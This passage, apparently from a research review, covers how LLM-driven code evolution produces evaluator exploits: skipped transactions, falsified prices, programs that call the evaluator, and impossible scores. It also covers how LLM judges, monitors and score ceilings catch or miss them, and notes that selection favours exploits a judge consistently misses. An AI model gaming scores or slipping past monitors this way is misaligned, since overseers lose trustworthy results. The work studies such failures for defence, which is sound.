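Independent sampling could still have returned an exploit, even though it would not have let one spread. At a rate of one exploit per 8,000 candidates, the control pool had about a 63% chance of containing at least one, and any exploit would have had the highest score. The pool apparently contained none, possibly by luck.

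Keeping the best of several evolutionary runs is also a form of best-of-$n$. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with the single-transaction exploit, so a developer who kept the best run would have ended up with the exploit 5% of the time with one run, 15% with three, 44% with ten, and 100% with all 40. On PRISM, taking the best of 40 runs without checking the requests served would have returned an invalid program for all three methods.

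Exploits can also distort comparisons of methods by average score. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 per run, ahead of EvoX's 4,255 and OpenEvolve's 4,229. If its two exploits scored about the same, its other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put it last.

Populations also lose diversity without any exploit. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) measured this directly in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, which the numerical benchmarks did not. They represented each candidate's content as a list of numbers and defined diversity as one minus the average similarity between candidates. In searches that built on earlier candidates, diversity fell during the run and was lower than among candidates the model produced independently from one starting point.

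Rejecting new candidates that resembled existing ones generally raised diversity but rarely improved the best score. On circle packing, searches without such a rule averaged 2.44, compared with 2.04 to 2.34 for searches with one, though the margins of error overlap. High-scoring searches on Cloudcast also lost diversity. Diversity loss therefore seems most harmful when the population narrows around a poor program or an exploit.

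### Evolution and sampling at equal cost

Developers accept the risks of inheritance because they expect better programs. Earlier comparisons usually gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt contains the program to be changed and part of the archive, so each new program in the audited runs took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. Equal numbers of programs therefore gave evolution about six times as many tokens.

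Oved and colleagues compared evolution with sampling at equal token cost on 15 pairings of task and method. Evolution led by 5% or less in 11 pairings and trailed by 1% in another. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23% to 28%. They suggest that a long series of improvements to a good program helps more on this problem than on the other four, where a fresh attempt is almost as good.

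The comparison stopped when the pool of 8,000 samples ran out. By then evolution had used only about a fifth of its logged programs and was still improving, while sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks, so evolution's lead would probably be larger with a bigger budget.

The results also depend on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar pattern on the two geometry problems, with leads of 1% to 7% on circle packing and 17% to 26% on Heilbronn. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by an average of 30% on the three systems tasks, and by 53% to 59% on Cloudcast. The audit of the Gemini runs found no scheduling exploit among 118 winners, but three Cloudcast winners reported incorrect prices.

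A separate comparison in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) is consistent with the main result. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and a second simple method matched or beat it on six. The second method shows the model randomly chosen earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores, so it has inheritance and a death penalty for broken programs but no selection for the objective. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of the individual results may be due to chance.

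### Gains that shrink on new data

Even a valid winner may be worse than its score suggests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes an AlphaEvolve search for better probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. These probes were meant to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve started from a standard design, tried about 2,500 others, and closed about half the gap in test error between that design and the best possible probe.

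The gains were smaller on test data than on validation data. Kramár and colleagues think that a large early improvement came partly from noise, since the same design performs better or worse depending on its random starting weights. They reduced this noise by training each candidate several times.

The score AlphaEvolve optimised also left out jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and false alarms on very long ordinary prompts. The table compares the starting design with one found early in the search and one found at the end.

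| Error on test data | Starting design | Early design | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted total | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| False alarms on very long ordinary prompts | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The search made large gains on attacks hidden in long prompts, but both omitted errors increased. Omission did not always do harm, since the share of missed attacks fell from 43% to 28% on another set of jailbreaks, in which Gemini had disguised attacks as stories.

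Gideoni and colleagues saw a similar drop in agents that automated searches had found for solving competition mathematics problems. Agents from all three search methods lost more than 10% in accuracy between the validation and test questions, compared with about 5% for a simple majority vote. The test questions were probably harder, but that can't explain the whole drop, because the agents also did worse when re-tested on the validation questions. One remedy is to test every candidate briefly and re-test only the top 20% at length, which the researchers estimate costs half as much as testing every candidate at length.

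### Checks during and after the search

A coverage check works like the stress limit on the welded beam. It also measures the size of the violation. One scheduler left out 297 transactions and another about 45. The 600-run audit applied the check as a death penalty after the search had ended. This corrects the reported winner but cannot recover the valid programs that an exploit displaced. Running the same check during the search would have stopped the exploit from becoming a parent and added only one number per candidate.

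Rerunning a program cannot catch an error in the evaluator. Cloudcast's simulator calculates a plan's price from network data that the program submits, so a program can submit false prices and get the same low bill every time it runs. Oved and colleagues caught programs that did this by comparing the submitted network with the real one. Removing one such program lowered EvoX's lead on Cloudcast from 8% to 5%.

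#### Score ceilings

Sakarvadia and colleagues found a different Cloudcast exploit by reading the programs. One program searched the computer's list of running functions for the evaluator, used it to price several plans, and submitted the cheapest. Such a program is useless without an evaluator to call. Genuine programs reached a score of about 0.01, while exploits typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. The score is one divided by one plus the cost in dollars, so this cutoff excludes any plan that appears to cost less than about $66. The best genuine plans cost about $99.

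Such a ceiling is easy to apply, but it lets through any exploit that scores below it and would also reject a real breakthrough that scores above it. A mathematically proven limit is safer. For 26 circles packed in a unit square, the circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so their radii cannot sum to more than $\sqrt{26/\pi}$, or about 2.88. The best packings reach about 2.636. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* used a ceiling of 3 for this problem, which cannot reject a valid packing but would accept an impossible score of 2.9.

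#### Judges that bar programs from breeding

Vesper, the system in that study, bars programs from becoming parents if its reviewer agent flags them, so the reviewer acts as another death penalty. The table shows the circle-packing results for two models, each with two runs per row.

| Model writing the programs | Judge | Highest score recorded | Highest score up to 3 | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
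| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 | – |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.62721 | 2.62721 | 0% |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.63586 | 2.63586 | – |

The judge kept absurd scores out of the population. When the stronger model could also consult a database of earlier attempts, the judge flagged 16.6% of its programs. It flagged none of the weaker model's. This fits the study's conclusion that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

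It is less clear that the judge improved the search. The study reports that the judge helped gpt-5.2-codex, but the best valid score was the same without it. Among runs with the database, those with a judge did slightly worse than those without one (2.63110 against 2.63599). Vesper divides its population into five groups of up to five programs and takes 30% of parents from the lower-scoring four-fifths of a group, so valid programs may have kept being chosen as parents even after an exploit had the top score. A ceiling applied at the end would then be enough to recover a good answer, which was not possible in the three scheduling runs.

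*Frontis-MA1* (2026) also uses a judge to save computation. While a model learned to write machine-learning programs, a language model read each program before it ran. Flagged programs received a fixed score of −0.5 without running. A typical exploit was to shuffle the sample answers supplied with a task and submit them.

### When selection acts on the judge

The few measured error rates suggest that a judge can miss many exploits. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of 308 programming problems, tested a language-model judge that missed six exploits, about as many as it caught, and raised two false alarms. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) tested three judges on programs for graphics processors. They were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time, on sets of only 30 programs where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The two studies of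 judges that flag exploits inside a search or training run, Vesper's and *Frontis-MA1*, don't give error rates for their judges. Vesper's judge flagged about 236 programs in four runs with gpt-5.2-codex. It missed no program with an impossible score, but it could have missed milder exploits.

A judge's average error rate matters less than whether it repeats the same mistakes. Suppose it misses 20% of exploits. If the misses are random, it will still reject about 80% of an exploit's descendants, which slows the spread. If it misses an exploit because the code looks ordinary, it will probably accept the descendants too, and the exploit can spread as if there were no judge. Selection favours exploits that the judge consistently misses, just as it favoured Ofria's organisms that stopped replicating only during the test.

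Some judges give a suspicion score instead of a verdict. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses scores from 0 to 10 and sets the threshold so that the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers in a held-out sample. This fixes the false-alarm rate before training begins, but the miss rate can still change as training changes the answers. As with any limit, surviving exploits may gather just below the threshold.

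*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a search in which Samvelyan and colleagues evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers. A reward model scored how unsafe each answer was. The search found prompts so unlike ordinary text that the reward model began to rate safe answers as unsafe, and these prompts were then used as parents for new prompts. The researchers switched to a judge that compares answers with each other, which was harder to fool.

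A replacement judge gives selection a new target, so researchers need to measure the judge's error rate during the search as well as before it. People could label random samples of accepted candidates from the start and end of a run. If the later sample contained more exploits, the judge's protection would be weakening.
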